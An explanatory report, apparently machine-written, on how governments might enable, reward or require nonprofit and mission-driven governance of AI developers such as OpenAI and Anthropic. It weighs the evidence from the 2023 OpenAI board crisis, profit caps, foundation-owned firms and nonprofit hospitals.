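# Government policy options for encouraging nonprofit and mission-driven governance of AI developers

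## What mission-driven governance is, and why governments take an interest

Mission-driven governance is any arrangement that legally requires a company to be run with a public purpose weighed against investors' returns or placed ahead of them. Two of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers have it in some form. A charity controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a trust whose members own no shares in the company elects most of the board. Google and Meta, which build competing systems, are conventional companies.

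Governance is mission-driven only if the mission has legal effect. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, but it was not legally binding, as AP's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out. A mission has legal effect only if somebody can act on it, such as a director who may cite it to justify a costly decision or a charity that can remove directors who neglect it.

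Founders and their lawyers devised most of the governance arrangements that AI developers now use. Governments got involved later, mostly in reaction to events, especially OpenAI's proposal to loosen its own structure. The case for governments to do more than react rests on a claim about who bears the risks of AI and who decides how much risk to take.

### Control of an ordinary company

Shareholders elect a board of directors, usually with one vote per share. The board hires and fires the chief executive, approves budgets and pay, and makes major decisions such as whether to sell the company. Directors owe legal duties of care and loyalty, called fiduciary duties, and shareholders can sue directors who breach them. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the prevailing norm favours shareholders' financial returns when safety and profit conflict. McDonnell and Rozenshtein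 (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, treat that norm as the main reason to doubt that ordinary companies will restrain themselves.

The norm is less strict than it sounds, because under the business judgment rule courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal stake in the outcome. The board of an ordinary AI company could delay a risky product, describe the delay as good for the company's long-run value, and expect a court not to intervene. The law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that safety-minded managers have this leeway, but argue that other pressures still push managers towards profit. Shareholders can replace a board that disappoints them without going to court, and executives paid in shares have a financial reason of their own to pursue profit.

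Young companies face the pressure earlier and more directly. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms, which invest in start-ups in exchange for shares, normally also ask for board seats and as a group often hold most of the votes. If the company runs short of money, new investors may insist on a new board before they pay. Each round of fundraising is therefore also a negotiation over control, and AI developers raise money often and in very large amounts.

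### Legal forms that put a mission beside or above profit

A nonprofit may earn money but may not distribute profit to owners. This ban is an example of an asset lock, a legal rule that stops an organisation's assets or profits from passing to private owners. A charity is a nonprofit with a legally recognised public purpose. In the United States, the state attorney general, who is the state's chief law officer, supervises charities and their assets on the public's behalf.

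The nonprofit form limits how much capital a developer can raise. A nonprofit can borrow, sell services and accept donations, but it cannot sell shares, and the best AI systems cost far more than donors have been willing to give. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also point out that nonprofit boards typically choose their own successors and face neither shareholder votes nor shareholder lawsuits, so a board that misreads its mission, or serves itself, may stay in place for a long time.

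A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' money interests, the interests of those it affects and a stated public benefit. It can sell shares like any other company. But the duty is to balance, not to put the mission first, and shareholders still elect the directors unless the company arranges otherwise. The form protects directors who want to weigh the public interest. It does little to compel directors who do not. Anthropic, a PBC itself, conceded as much in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*: the form permits balancing without making directors accountable to anyone besides stockholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein are harsher, and think a company could use the public benefit as a pretext while pursuing profit, with nothing in the form to stop it. (Some states have a similar form under the name "benefit corporation".)

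Other arrangements change who chooses the directors. A mission guardian is a person or body, such as a charity's board or a trust, that holds control rights over a company to protect its mission rather than to earn a return. The guardian appoints or removes directors, and investors cannot outvote it. In the oldest version, foundation ownership, a self-governing foundation with no owners controls a business. This arrangement is common in Denmark, where a foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, and rare in the United States, where tax rules discourage it. A trust can also act as guardian by holding special shares with the power to elect directors.

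Under a capped-return structure, investors can receive up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that goes to the mission. OpenAI used this structure from 2019 until 2025. A cap removes investors' reason to pursue the very largest profits, but investors still below the cap have the same incentives as any other shareholder.

Developers combine these forms, which can separate control of a company from financial ownership. A body can have the sole right to appoint a company's directors while owning a minority of its shares, or none.

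### Who controls the main developers in December 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations did not cover the cost of its research, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns, controlled by the nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. This would have been a conversion, meaning a change that removes or weakens a mission-driven structure. After public objections and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan, and in October 2025 it completed a different reorganisation.

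The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. It has this power even though it held only 26% of the shares when the reorganisation closed, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Returns are no longer capped, and all holders own ordinary stock. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are meant to oversee, which OpenAI defends as a way to avoid fragmented governance. The Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). OpenAI's shares do not yet trade publicly, but its president expects the company to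 be ready for an offering in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation with a mission guardian, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share that raised $81.3 billion, the largest in history according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The trust kept its powers through the offering. It elects four of the seven directors, and the co-founders hold a special share that carries a majority of the vote for the other three (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The trustees own no Anthropic equity, which Anthropic (2026) stressed when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July.

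Most other large developers have nothing comparable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, classes Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as for-profit companies. At Google's parent and at Meta, founders hold shares with extra votes, which shield management from other investors but do not commit anyone to a public purpose. The Institute also reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024. A year later, xAI was still describing itself in court as one.

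LawZero is at the opposite end of the range from Google. It is a nonprofit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 with philanthropic money to research safer designs for AI. It has no investors to satisfy, and it does not try to match the commercial developers in scale. This is roughly what OpenAI's history would suggest for an organisation that cannot sell shares.

### The argument for a public interest in company structure

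Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. AI's externalities vary widely in size. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's examples range from harm to individuals, such as bad health advice or defamation, through propaganda, surveillance and job loss, to the possibility that AI helps someone build weapons of mass destruction or itself acts against humanity. In the worst cases, nearly all the loss would fall on people who never dealt with the developer.

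Owners who seek profit will give too little weight to losses that fall on others, because they receive the gains from moving fast and pay for only part of the damage. Lawsuits can shift some of the cost back to the company, but shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, and no company has the assets to compensate for a catastrophe. As the potential harm grows, the owners' financial incentive to prevent it therefore shrinks relative to the damage everyone else would suffer.

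The usual remedy for an externality is regulation, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that regulators can keep up, which is a more contestable part of their argument. The companies know far more about their systems than officials do, may win over the agencies that supervise them, and can move research abroad. Governments that want AI for military use may also not want to restrain it. If outside control is weak for these reasons, control from inside might fill part of the gap, provided the people who hold it can see what the company is doing and do not profit from taking risks.

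Some of this has become outdated since 2024. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now evaluates advanced models, including their capabilities relevant to national security. But expertise is still scarce enough that some of the same people serve both government and AI developers. Paul Christiano, a senior adviser at the Center, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. He will recuse himself at the Center from all OpenAI matters and from model evaluations.

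Officials who cannot judge an AI system may still be able to judge an AI company's governance, which is an easier task. A corporate lawyer can read a charter to find out who can dismiss the directors, and governments employ plenty of corporate lawyers. But a charter shows only who holds power. It is harder to tell in advance whether the holders will use it well, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps told AP that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

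The externalities also include potential benefits to outsiders, such as new medicines and higher productivity. A mission guardian that is too cautious would impose a loss on outsiders that no shareholder vote could correct. McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept slower progress in exchange for reducing an existential risk. People who think that risk is remote will weigh the tradeoff differently, and much of the disagreement over these policies stems from differing estimates of the risk. Both sides have reason to heed McDonnell and Rozenshtein's other warning that reassuring governance structures may lead regulators to oversee developers less than they should.

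### The competitor problem

Even if a mission guardian does restrain its company, the public may be no safer, because a single careless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see little gain in caution at OpenAI or Anthropic if Google or Microsoft presses ahead. This objection is weaker for everyday harms, since a developer that tests its medical advice properly protects its own users even if no rival does the same. It is strongest for the extreme risks, which founders and scholars most often cite in favour of unusual structures.

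A developer that exercises restraint may also fall behind its competitors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argued in October 2024 that conventional companies can promise investors more, and so should find it easier to raise money for computing power and hire the best engineers. OpenAI was then seeking $6.5 billion at a $150 billion valuation, and they wondered whether even that would be enough.

Mission-driven developers have fared better than this prediction. By June 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), and Anthropic's offering in November broke the record. Investors evidently will fund a company that they cannot control. However, they were buying ordinary equity with no limit on its gains. OpenAI had ended its caps on returns in a restructuring that its leaders called necessary to secure further investment. Two companies during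 a boom are limited evidence, but they suggest that investors give up votes more readily than returns. This matters to legislators choosing which feature of a structure to protect, because a guardian's appointment rights appear to deter less investment than a limit on profit does.

Staff can constrain a mission-driven board more than money does. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him. According to Fan and Nguyen, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to follow him, and he was back within a week. The board had all the legal power it needed, but a conventional rival with money to spend made that power very hard to use.

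OpenAI's charter included a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable general AI before OpenAI did. The promise depends on one developer's judgement of another, and the conventional companies have made no equivalent promise. Only a government could make a rule that binds all developers at once.

### What governments can do, and which government can do it

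Public authorities can make a mission-driven structure available, reward it or require it. These measures differ most in what they do about competitors.

Governments can enable mission-driven governance by creating a legal form that founders could not create, or could not make durable, by private contract, and leaving them free to choose it. Delaware did this with the public benefit corporation, and Danish law does it for foundations. Enabling costs the public little and coerces nobody. But it does not reduce the competitor problem, because developers that choose restraint still bear the full competitive disadvantage.

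Governments can reward mission-driven governance with tax relief, grants, an advantage in bidding for contracts, or lighter supervision. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that a regulator that requires safety tests could let well-governed companies design more of their own tests, or could inspect those companies less often. They also suggest creating a body that holds patents and trade secrets and shares them only with companies that have proper governance and commit to safeguards. A large enough reward would offset the disadvantage mission-driven developers face against conventional rivals. But an authority would need criteria for deciding whether a developer's governance qualifies, and any such criteria encourage companies to adopt whichever qualifying structure is least inconvenient. Some rewards will also go to developers that would have kept their structure anyway.

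Requiring a mission-driven structure makes it a condition of developing AI at all. This removes conventional competitors within the jurisdiction, though not those abroad, and is the riskiest option if the structure turns out to have no effect. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discussed compulsion as the extreme case and considered the evidence for the OpenAI and Anthropic governance models unsettled at best.

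In the United States no single authority holds all the necessary powers.

| Power | Who holds it in the United States | Use for mission-driven governance |
|---|---|---|
| Company law | State legislatures and courts, Delaware's above all | Create legal forms and set directors' duties |
| Charity law | State attorneys general and courts | Supervise charitable assets and contest conversions |
| Tax | Congress and the Internal Revenue Service; states for their own taxes | Exempt nonprofits and set limits on charities that own businesses |
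| Spending | Congress and state legislatures, through their agencies | Attach governance conditions to grants, computing time or investment |
| Purchasing | Each government, for its own contracts | Prefer or demand certain structures in suppliers |
| Securities law | Mainly Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, alongside stock exchange rules | Make companies that sell shares to the public disclose who controls them |

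The division has odd results. Exchange rules, for example, treat a mission guardian much like any dominant shareholder. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" on Nasdaq and may skip some of the usual governance rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on its filing. Meanwhile, the attorneys general of two states became responsible for OpenAI's future. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, thinks such offices lack the resources and political will to do this and foresees a patchwork of conflicting rules. He proposes a federal charter, under which one national authority would approve and monitor the structure of each leading developer.

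He wrote five months before the two states finished their review. It ended with the nonprofit still in control and with new safety commitments, so state supervision may be more valuable than he suggested. A single federal authority would be better funded and more consistent. But companies would then have only one agency to win over, and a government with its own military interests in AI would make the decision.

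Other countries divide these powers differently. The British Parliament can legislate on all of these subjects. Members of the European Union write most of their own company, charity and tax law, but EU rules limit their subsidies and purchasing. A country where no leading developer is incorporated cannot rewrite OpenAI's charter or appoint Anthropic's trustees, but it can still decide what to buy, what to fund and what to require of companies that sell to its citizens.

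## Whether governance structure changes what AI developers do

A government that supports mission-driven governance, whether with money or with lighter rules, needs some reason to think that it changes what developers do. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, sets two conditions. The structure must improve decisions at a range of companies, not only at a few exceptional ones. It must also preserve the value it is supposed to protect, because a structure that leaves developers short of money and talent could do society more harm by delaying technology than it prevents.

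Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, thinks the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic can meet both conditions but will not do so reliably. He calls the idea fragile but not defective. He argues mostly from theory because he considers two companies too small a sample to generalise from. Some of his arguments fit the developers' history better than others.

### Formal and informal control

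Weiss's main objection is that a mission guardian's formal powers, such as appointing directors, often count for less than the informal control held by anyone who can withhold something the company cannot do without. Investors have this control whenever the company needs another round of funding. Large technology companies have it because they supply AI developers with computing power as well as money. A celebrated founder can threaten to leave and take the best engineers.

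In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had full control of the business and no duty to protect its investors, whom OpenAI had advised to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November they removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. Microsoft, which held 49% of the business, had a few minutes' warning. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, cite press reports that directors also worried he was turning research into products too quickly, but they acknowledge that the real motives may have been personal.

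Over the next five days the directors kept their legal authority, but investors, Microsoft and almost all the staff opposed them. Investors led by Thrive Capital campaigned for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, and one replied that its destruction might be consistent with the mission. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, and almost all the staff signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Fried and Reiter note that the signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal, and Mira Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive. On 22 November the board gave in. All but one of the directors who had removed Altman left the board, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to its meetings.

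The episode reveals little about how a well-prepared intervention would go. The directors' public statement gave no safety reason, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a decision nobody had explained to them. A guardian that could show staff alarming test results might persuade more of them to stay. Still, the episode is good evidence that guardians need the cooperation of people who are free to leave. It also suggests that structure changed a decision, though only for five days. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused such a crisis.

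Weiss uses a numerical example to argue that even a perfectly public-spirited guardian will sometimes give in to investor pressure. A start-up has one product, and a safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10 points. An investor threatens to cut off funding, which would close the company, unless the product goes on sale immediately without the feature. The guardian gives in if the product would do more good than harm even without the feature, and otherwise lets the company close. Weiss compares this guardian with one under no pressure. The last column of the table below adds a board that does what the investor wants.

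| Product's value without the feature (with it) | Result with a guardian under no pressure | Result with a guardian under pressure | Result with a board that obeys the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 (−5) | 0: no release | 0: no release | −15: release |
| −5 (5) | 5: release with feature | 0: no release | −5: release |
| 5 (15) | 15: release with feature | 5: release without feature | 5: release without feature |

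Society loses 5 points to pressure in the second row and 10 in the third, which is Weiss's point. Yet the pressured guardian does better than the obedient board in the first two rows and no worse in the third. Partial control therefore has some value, provided the guardian is willing to let the company fail.

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 exposed a problem with that proviso. If the company had collapsed, its staff would probably have rebuilt its products at Microsoft. The zeros in the table would then be negative, and a guardian who foresees this has less reason to refuse. Informal control therefore weakens a guardian most when a rival is ready to take over the abandoned work.

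### Whether guardians know enough to intervene

Managers can harm the public because their interests differ from the public's, or because they misjudge a risk. Weiss calls these conflict and competence problems. A guardian with no shares in the company has less of a conflict, but may know less about the technology than the people it overrules. It may miss a danger, or block a safe product because it suspects the founder's reassurances are self-interested.

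The skills that matter depend on the product. Weiss imagines an AI system that controls nuclear missiles. Anybody can see what would happen if it escaped human control, but only a technical expert can judge how likely that is. With a system that picks songs, the effects on culture are harder to understand than the system itself. Guardians with a background in public policy may do well at judging cultural effects, but Weiss expects founders to be better at judging technical risks. This makes the objection more serious for AI than it may look, because the extreme risks that founders cite to justify unusual structures mostly resemble the missile case.

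There is some evidence that OpenAI's guardians knew too little. According to press accounts that Fried and Reiter cite, the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward, when it was too late to stop the launch. But a lack of information is easier to fix than a lack of ability. Weiss bases his picture of the all-knowing founder on studies of very young start-ups, where the product is still largely an idea in the founder's head. A mature developer has test results and staff who can explain them. A guardian with a right to see those results and its own technical advisers would not have to take the founder's word. OpenAI's nonprofit board now includes Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

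### Limits on profit

A cap on returns is supposed to make investors and employees less eager to take risks for money. Weiss doubts it will, partly because many investors in AI want something other than a financial return. Deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital that generative AI start-ups raised in 2023. Such investors often want customers for their computing services or early access to technology, and a cap limits neither. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture units in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.

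He also argues that a cap on payouts can lead investors to oppose safety measures. Suppose two shareholders each own half of a company worth $100 million. A proposed safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because it costs more than it saves. The company gains $5 million on average, so a shareholder with no cap expects to gain $2.5 million and votes in favour. A shareholder whose payout is capped at $50 million gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails, and therefore expects to lose $2.5 million and votes against. If the cap were $500 million, both would vote in favour, because neither outcome would bring the payout near the cap.

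The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on Weiss's choice to treat the safety feature as a gamble. A shareholder with capped returns dislikes all gambles, including reckless product launches. Many precautions work more like insurance, which costs a little and prevents a large loss, so such a shareholder has good reason to like them. A cap therefore helps when haste is a bigger gamble than safety, as it usually is for extreme risks.

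OpenAI's cap on investor returns was too high to show much about whether such caps change behavior. Investors had agreed to limits of up to 100 times their money, and few can have expected to make more than that. The cap was in force in November 2023 and did not stop investors or employees from defending their holdings. New investors still came to dislike it. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made part of its funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped company with an uncapped one, according to reporting that Fried and Reiter cite.

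### The cost of an unusual structure

Weiss's second condition concerns money and talent. Venture capital firms expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few enormous successes to cover the losses, so a cap on returns removes the outcome they most need. They also want a say in when to sell the company. If a guardian has that say instead, the firms will pay less for their shares or invest elsewhere. Founders may work less hard for a company that can dismiss them on debatable ethical grounds, and engineers may prefer a rival's uncapped shares.

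Weiss accepts that these costs vary with bargaining power. Investors competed to fund OpenAI and Anthropic and overlooked features they would have refused in other companies. He treats the two companies as exceptions and concludes that a policy designed around them would burden ordinary start-ups.

That is a good argument against requiring guardians at every AI start-up, but it is much weaker against a policy aimed at the few developers of the most advanced systems, because only companies with exceptional access to capital can build those systems. Weiss's point about bargaining power still gives officials a reason to watch developers as their need for money grows. OpenAI's investors pressed harder for changes to its structure when it needed more money from them.

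He also thinks that legal forms such as the PBC add little, since directors of ordinary companies already have wide discretion and investors rarely sue the founders they fund. A company can write a guardian's veto into an ordinary charter. If so, governments should care less about a company's legal form than about who can appoint its directors and what those people can block.

### The case for guardians

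McDonnell and Rozenshtein share Weiss's doubts about the PBC form but reach a more hopeful view. They think guardians differ from that form because guardians change who selects the decision-makers, which works without anyone bringing a lawsuit. Directors who do not fear dismissal by shareholders can also take a longer view of the company's interests.

Some of the effect would be invisible from outside, because a chief executive who expects the directors to reject a dangerous project may never propose it. The public record therefore overstates failure to some degree, since the press covers confrontations rather than quiet compliance. This is a reason for caution about the case studies below, but a company whose board has never visibly intervened could also use it to claim that its governance works.

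McDonnell and Rozenshtein want governance structure to supplement regulation, with each making up for some of the other's failures. This answers part of Weiss's critique. He shows that guardians are too unreliable to serve as a benchmark for public policy, but an unreliable safeguard can still be useful as a second one. It then matters how much the safeguard costs and whether officials become less vigilant because it exists.

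### Drift towards profit

Even a structure that works at first may weaken. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments "amoral drift". In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company, planning to raise its profits by dropping those commitments. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, and so sells, even if most would prefer the company to stay as it was. Boards anticipate such bids and drop the commitments themselves to stay independent.

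A guardian that controls the board can block such a takeover. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that AI developers' missions are more at risk from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and business partners who are indispensable to the company and also own a share of its future profits. OpenAI and Anthropic took power away from shareholders in general, but then gave shares to the people they depended on most. The behaviour of OpenAI's staff in November 2023 fits this account well, although loyalty to Altman and fear for their jobs would have led them to act the same way.

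The chapter also finds a gap in the supervision of Anthropic's trust. According to the company's legal advisers, the trustees can be sued by Anthropic or by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Stockholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but they have no obvious reason to sue over unsafe conduct that is profitable.

The prediction of drift has come partly true. OpenAI's profit cap is gone, but the nonprofit kept control because two attorneys general insisted on it. Drift went furthest where no outside authority resisted it. Anthropic's trust already had the right to elect most of the board when the company relaxed a safety commitment in February 2026. Anthropic had previously paused development of models that it might class as dangerous. It said it would stop doing so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a Wall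 Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite. The trustees may have thought this sensible, since pausing alone might achieve nothing, or they may have been unable to prevent it. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot use the change to judge whether the structure works.

The broadest comparison so far is *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), by Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada. It examines how the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic relate to their conduct. All three claim to benefit humanity, but only Google DeepMind belongs to a conventional corporation. OpenAI has also changed form twice, which allows a comparison over time. If structure had a strong effect, Google should behave differently from the other two, and OpenAI's behavior should have changed with its form.

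Lévesque finds instead that all three companies converge on resolving tensions between mission and money in favour of money. She attributes this to the amount of capital that AI requires. In her advance summary, *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), she predicts that stock market listings will weaken the mission further, but will also give activist shareholders and securities law more influence over the companies.

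This is evidence against a large effect, but it does not rule out a modest one. The companies also differ in their founders, products and finances, and three cases are too few to separate these influences from that of structure. Founders who worry about safety are more likely to choose a guardian, which should make mission-driven developers look more careful than Google even if their structures had no effect. Lévesque's finding of convergence is therefore stronger evidence against a structural effect than it would otherwise be. But competition may have pushed all three toward similar behavior, and nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved with no nonprofit above it.

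The pressure to raise capital may also ease. Lévesque cites a filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A company this close to covering its running costs can refuse an investor more easily than one that will run out of money in months. Anthropic's spending on infrastructure may still keep it dependent on outside finance.

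### Guardians who answer to no one

While the critics so far worry that guardians will do too little, Fried and Reiter of Harvard University worry that they may also do too much. A guardian that investors cannot remove, with a mission as open-ended as benefiting humanity, answers to nobody in particular. It may both harm investors and set back its own mission, which they call "double trouble". They know of only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

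When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate board for the subsidiary. Most of the directors were independent and chose their own successors. These independent directors had authority over the brand's social mission and integrity, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about two decades. In July 2021, the independent directors decided, over Unilever's objections, to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.

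Several US states sold their Unilever securities in response, and years of litigation followed. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, though other factors may explain the loss. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, so the directors' action strengthened the business they had wanted to end. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025, and the new owner introduced term limits that disqualified the chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct. The former directors are contesting these changes in court.

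Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors removed Altman at least partly for safety reasons, but he returned and most of them left. Researchers with a reputation for caution, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to start competing companies.

Both stories allow another reading. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, blames the trouble at Ben & Jerry's on a parent company whose power over its subsidiary nobody checked. The independent directors could make an announcement, but Unilever controlled the operations and could reverse its effect. At OpenAI, too, the mission suffered after investors and staff defeated the guardians. A guardian with too little power to carry out its decisions will also fail at its mission, and making it answerable to investors would not help. (Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration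 connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

Still, Fried and Reiter are right that good intentions do not make a guardian competent, and that its character can change. The people who set up the Ben & Jerry's board in 2000 did not foresee a conflict over Israel. Directors who choose their own successors can drift from a mission as easily as managers can, and an official who helps to entrench a guardian is trusting future directors who have not yet been chosen.

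Anthropic's founders limited this risk with what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". As the two described it in May 2026, before the company's listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and so presumably dismiss them. Anthropic had not disclosed the required majority, which rises over time. The switch protects investors from unreasonable trustees, but it also weakens trustees when a reasonable decision would cost investors money. Even if stockholders never use it, trustees may avoid provoking them.

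### Companies that foundations own

Foundation ownership has a much longer record than anything in AI. Studies of Danish companies have mostly tested the prediction from economics that a business without a profit-seeking owner will be badly run. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-controlled companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did at least as well as the others. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than those with other kinds of owner.

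McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe the wider research on foundation-owned companies as mixed but fairly positive on financial performance, with somewhat lower risk. Evidence on social performance is scarcer, but suggests that these companies do as well as ordinary ones or better. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that they do better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's management and think of themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards lack that distance. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which may be too short for them to start thinking like owners.

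Because of selection, the Danish results overstate the effect of foundation ownership. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so foundation-owned companies start out strong, and some of their later profits and longevity would have come under any owner. Their low debt and stable management may likewise reflect the habits of founders who wanted their companies to last.

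Foundation ownership can also be expensive. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company planned to sell its stake, but abandoned the sale after Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed it. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, found that Hershey's share price rose by more than 25% relative to the market on news of the sale and fell by nearly 12% on the cancellation. Investors evidently thought the company would be worth much more under another owner, although part of the rise was the premium that any buyer pays for control.

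The larger difficulty is that these foundations mostly want what other shareholders want. Hershey's trust needs dividends to run a school. The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk exists to give the company a stable base and to fund research and other good causes, and both depend on the company's profits. Fried and Reiter therefore deny that either company can reassure OpenAI's investors, since a mission to make AI benefit humanity may require giving up profits. For the same reason, the Danish evidence is useful to governments mainly on Weiss's second condition. It suggests that a guardian need not ruin a business, but it offers little insight into whether a guardian will restrain a profitable company for the sake of outsiders.

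### Nonprofit hospitals and nursing homes

Health care offers more direct evidence on that question, because nonprofit and for-profit organisations do the same work there and researchers can measure what happens to patients. Devereaux and colleagues (Canadian Medical Association Journal, 2002) pooled 15 observational studies covering more than 26,000 hospitals and 38 million patients. The risk of death for adults was about 2% higher in for-profit hospitals than in nonprofit ones in relative terms, so a risk of 5% would become 5.1%.

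The gap seems to be wider in nursing homes, whose residents are often less able to complain or leave. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore et al., 2009) reviewed 82 studies. All statistically significant comparisons favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The rest had mixed results or found no clear difference. On average, nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had about 9% lower odds of pressure sores.

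Most of these studies compared organisations as they found them, so selection could explain some of the gap. Nonprofit homes may attract healthier or wealthier residents, or operate where nurses are easier to hire. Grabowski and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of nursing home ownership on the quality of post-acute care*, reduced this problem by using the distance between patients and nursing homes. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, and whether the nearest one is nonprofit has little to do with how ill they are. Patients who went to nonprofit homes because of where they lived returned to hospital less often and recovered more mobility, which suggests that ownership itself made some difference.

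Hospitals that changed ownership provide weaker evidence that structure affects behavior. *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (Joynt, Orav and Jha, 2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals' finances improved more, and the study found no accompanying rise in death rates or fall in the quality of care. Structure may matter less than the simpler comparisons suggest, or the converted hospitals may already have been behaving like businesses, in which case blocking the conversions would have protected little.

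The hospital results may exaggerate what a guardian can do at OpenAI or Anthropic, because both have many outside shareholders and a nonprofit hospital has none. The results apply more directly to a pure nonprofit such as LawZero. They may also understate how much governance matters for AI developers. Hospitals face inspections and lawsuits over harm to their own patients, which leaves owners less room to behave differently. Much of the harm from AI would fall on strangers, under rules that are still being written, so the motives of those in charge could matter more. The care studies can show that ownership sometimes affects quality where customers cannot easily judge it, but not what a guardian would do about a rare catastrophe.

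### What an official can expect from structure alone

A guardian with real appointment rights allows a company to exercise some restraint that investors would otherwise prevent. This is most likely to matter in decisions that cost money without threatening the company, such as delaying a release by a few months or turning down a lucrative contract, because employees and investors will seldom leave over them. When the company's survival or leadership is at stake, the employees and investors who can leave will probably decide the outcome, whatever the charter provides.

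There are too few AI cases to measure the effect, and the better evidence from health care suggests differences of a few per cent to perhaps 10 per cent on ordinary measures of quality. An effect of that size would not justify exempting a developer from safety rules because a trust elects its board, or spending heavily to persuade a conventional company to create such a trust. Laws that let founders set up a durable guardian are easier to justify because they cost the public little. Larger benefits make sense only if developers must in return accept conditions that help a guardian use its power, such as access to test results, technical advice independent of management, and an outside authority that can object if the guardian stops doing its job.

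## Deciding which developers qualify for support

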